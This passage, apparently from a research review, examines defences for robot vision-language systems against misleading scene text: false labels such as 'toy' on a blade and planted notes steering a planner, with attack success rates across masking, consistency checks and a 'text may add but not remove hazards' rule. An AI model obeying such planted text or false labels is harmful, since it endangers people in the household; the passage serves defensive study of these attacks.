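Masking text stops a false label from making a blade pass as a toy, but it can also hide a true warning. Suppose a white plastic bottle on a kitchen counter has "bleach" printed on it. Masking covers the word with a grey rectangle, which removes the clearest evidence of danger, so the model that describes the room might list the bottle along with the milk. In a system like AutoRT, the rule check would then receive an ordinary task about a bottle, and the robot could end up treating the bleach as a drink.

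Masking works against false labels as well as notes, as Hufe and colleagues found when they blurred the text in photographs. However, the text detector has to process every image, and the mask hides part of the object. For example, masking a sticker that runs the length of a blade would leave a plain strip along it.

Masking only suspicious text would preserve more of the text the robot needs. Ling and colleagues compared strict masking, which covered all text, with loose masking, which covered only words on a prepared list. They also tested instructions to ignore either all text in the surroundings (strict) or only text that was irrelevant or potentially harmful (loose). All four defenses lowered the attack's success rate, and strict masking lowered it most. The loose versions were less effective because the attack text looked harmless and could work without any of the listed words. A list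 would have the same problem with false labels, since "toy" and "lemonade" are ordinary words.

A robot could also leave the text in the picture and give the model a separate copy of it. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), one model extracted all the writing from an image, and the model under attack received that text with the image and the user's request. Combined with a "sandwich" prompt, which usually means repeating the user's request after the untrusted material, this cut attack success rates to 21%, 6% and 5% on three models. The images were digital, the attacks were instructions to use a software tool, and the team did not adapt the attacks to the defence. It is unknown whether a separate copy of the text would help a model reject a false label, because the word is still in the picture.

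*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) addresses false labels more directly. Its image encoder takes a written instruction along with the picture. An instruction to ignore text made the encoder more resistant to misleading words, and a different instruction made it read them. A robot could use such an encoder twice, once to identify an object by its appearance and once to read its label. So far the evidence comes from photographs with added words, not from a robot.

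A household could also guard against in-scene instructions by having the robot accept orders only from registered people. The robot could still read a note on the counter, but the note would have no authority. Burbano and colleagues think this kind of authentication suits a closed group, such as a household with a smart speaker, but not a street or a disaster zone, where a robot may need to follow a stranger's directions. Authentication would not stop a "toy" sticker on a blade from misleading the robot, because the sticker gives no order.

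### Weaker protection in 3D scenes

Li and Chen tested five defences against text on whiteboards, notes and billboards, and none produced results nearly as good as those from the sorting table. For four of the defences, they measured how often the text still changed the model's description of the scene.

| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Instruction to ignore orders in the image | 48.6 | 43.4 |
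| Prompt to find and disregard such orders before answering | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| Check for implausible geometry | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Check for consistency between views | 50.9 | 50.4 |

The geometry check looked for anomalies such as floating text or an object facing an unlikely direction. If it found one, the system added a warning to the prompt to ignore the text there. The check between views tested whether the object with the text changed position, size and orientation naturally as the camera moved. Both checks are better suited to text pasted into an image than to a physical sticker on a table, which has the correct perspective and so gives them little to detect.

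The remaining defence required the model to output a code word if an image contained any instructions and to answer the question otherwise. It missed every image with attack text and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of the clean ones. Li and Chen suggest that the text overrode the check. This is plausible, since the check and the answer came from a single call to the model, with the attack text in the input. The separate call on the sorting table did much better, although it was used for a different task.

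Instructions to the model helped much less here than on the sorting table, perhaps because Li and Chen's open question gave the model no specific command to return to. A robot that describes a room to find its own tasks also lacks such a command, so these weaker results are probably the better guide to task proposals. The models and attack texts also differed, however, and Li and Chen did not test masking.

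A physical check can work much better when the attack disturbs something that another sensor also measures. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the arm's apparent position in the camera image with its joint readings. A real arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, and in 5 of 20 with a computed pattern in view. In 20 further trials, the defence detected the pattern every time, and the arm completed the task in 16. A "toy" sticker doesn't change where the arm appears to be, so this check would not detect it.

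### Letting text add a hazard but never remove one

Writing may add to the hazards the robot has found, but may never remove one. This rule covers both the bleach bottle and the blade, even though the robot should believe one label and disregard the other. No published experiment appears to have tested the rule, so the case for it is inferred from failures it might have prevented.

One such failure occurred in Burbano and colleagues' simulated landing, where a false sign led the drone to the roof with debris on it. Under the rule, the debris would still have counted against that roof, regardless of any text there.

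To apply the rule, the robot would need to examine each object twice:

H = A ∪ T

Here A is the set of hazards a model finds in an image with the writing masked, T is the set of hazards named in the writing, and H contains everything in either set. If a model assessed the unmasked image instead, the word "toy" could cause it to leave the blade's sharpness out of A, and that hazard would then be missing from H unless the writing also named it.

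| Object | Hazard from appearance | Hazard from text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle with a true "bleach" label | Probably none | Bleach | Hazardous |
| Blade labelled "toy" | Sharp | None | Hazardous |
| Blunt plastic knife labelled "toy" | Probably sharp | None | Hazardous, wrongly |
| Cleaning fluid in a lemonade bottle | None | None | No hazard found |

The drawback of the rule is that the robot has to disregard the plastic knife's true label and leave a harmless toy on the floor until somebody confirms what it is. For most household objects, this is a small nuisance compared with handling a real knife as a toy.

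The rule fails for the lemonade bottle because neither its appearance nor its label reveals the danger. The robot could treat every liquid as hazardous, but then it could not rely on a label to identify real lemonade as safe. It would need a person's confirmation, or a record of where the bottle came from, before pouring a drink.

The rule also depends on the model recognising hazards by sight, so even a perfect rule would not protect against a blade that the model fails to recognise as sharp. Jindal and colleagues found models much worse at recognising risks in videos than in written scenarios, so A may often be incomplete. Masking could make this problem worse by covering part of the object.

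The rule should also limit how written warnings affect the robot's actions. Some of the most effective notes on the sorting table forbade the correct basket or declared it out of order, and the attack succeeded when the planner chose another one. If the rule accepted such a note as a hazard and let the robot look for an alternative, the note's writer could still steer the robot. When a hazard is indicated only by text, the robot should therefore stop or ask rather than choose a new action.

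Even then, a false warning can stop the robot, as the false report of a broken fridge did in Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen. Stopping is a tolerable failure for a robot that tidies toys, but it may be dangerous for one that is holding a hot pan or helping somebody to stand.

The rule doesn't cover every instruction that appears in a scene. For example, a note with the instruction "put the car keys in the bin" neither names a hazard nor removes one. The robot needs a separate restriction on who can give it orders.

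### Three remedies for a wrong name in the map

To address false labels, Iranmanesh and Liu propose three changes to the simulated household robot that picked up stickers instead of the objects it was meant to fetch. They have not tested any of the changes, but some details of the original experiment suggest where each might help.

Their first proposal is to confirm a name from several angles or distances before writing it into the semantic map. If a sticker misled the classifier in each view with probability p, and the views were independent, the chance of a wrong entry after k views would be

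p^k

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, this is 12.5%. But if the sticker faces the room and stays legible as the robot moves, the views aren't independent, and the chance could remain close to 50%. This is probably the usual problem, since in most of the successful attacks the robot picked up the sticker itself.

Confirmation looks more promising for the three cases in which the robot picked up a knife instead, because the knife and the writing might not appear in the same crop from another angle. It would not help if somebody put the sticker on the knife itself.

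Requiring several views would also make the robot miss more real targets. In the original experiment, real targets scored barely above the cut-off, so a slightly lower score from one angle would stop the robot from confirming them. The robot already failed to find its target in most episodes.

The second proposal is to detect printed text in a crop and treat CLIP's result as untrusted until another check supports it. This would flag both the stickers and the three knives. The proposal's value depends on the other check, which Iranmanesh and Liu do not specify. DETIC's name for the object is one candidate, but the claim that stickers don't affect DETIC is also untested.

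Another possibility is to mask the text and score the crop again. If the score falls below the cut-off, the original name depended on the text. This would expose a sticker that reads "cup", because a blank sticker doesn't look much like a cup. But the score of a sugar jar might also fall without its accurate label. The check can show that a name came from text, but it can't show that the text is wrong. In a kitchen full of packages, it would send many correctly named objects for further checking.

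The third proposal is to run the classifier on a new image just before the robot grasps the object. This would catch outdated names, for example after someone has removed the sticker. It might also correct a name the robot recorded from a bad angle. But the sticker was still in view in the successful attacks, so the same classifier could easily have repeated its mistake.

The fresh check just before the grasp would be more useful if the program scored the crop against "knife" and "sticker" as well as the requested name, "cup", and stopped if either scored higher. The depth sensor could provide separate evidence, since a cup is several centimetres tall and a sticker is flat. Depth would help less with a thin blade, which may look much like a flat plastic toy to the sensor.

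### Stopping when the view is poor

RoboSpoof's blurred trials showed that a bad image can lead to dangerous actions even without a false label. A robot that paused when its image was too blurred, or when something blocked its view of the object, might have avoided many of the attempts in those trials. The program controlling the pause could measure sharpness and obstruction without relying on the vision-language model's reported confidence.

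A pause of this kind gives little protection against misleading text, because such text is most effective in sharp, close, head-on images, the only ones the robot would act on. Ling and colleagues measured this with their real ground vehicle. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 30% as rougher ground blurred the images, and from 93% to 36% as the distance to the text grew from one metre to five. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees it was 12%, although people still rated the text moderately legible.

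Moving closer therefore gives the robot a better view of the blade but also makes the sticker easier to read. Combining the closer look with a check of the masked image would be safer, because the extra detail would then help the robot identify the object by sight.

If a better view doesn't settle the matter, the robot can ask a person, but models are poor at deciding when to ask. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested agents that answer questions about their surroundings and found that they failed to recognise ambiguous or incomplete questions. Larger models, different prompts and further training brought only superficial gains. The study attributes this to the agents relying on cues in the text of the question rather than on visual evidence. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) extends such tests to planners, which must choose between acting on a command and admitting uncertainty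 or asking for clarification. Neither study concerns false labels, but both are reasons not to let the model alone decide when to ask.

A fixed trigger might work better. The robot could name each object with and without its text, and ask whenever the two names conflict. It would ask about a knife labeled "toy", but could go on using the label "sugar" on a jar of white powder, because those names are compatible. This is also untested, and someone would have to decide which names conflict.

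Asking takes up people's time, which these systems are meant to save. The robot in *Tether* needed almost no human help, and one that asked about every doubtful label would need much more. The lemonade bottle wouldn't trigger a question, because "lemonade" is consistent with "a bottle of pale liquid". If the robot asked anyway, only someone who knew what was in the bottle could answer reliably.
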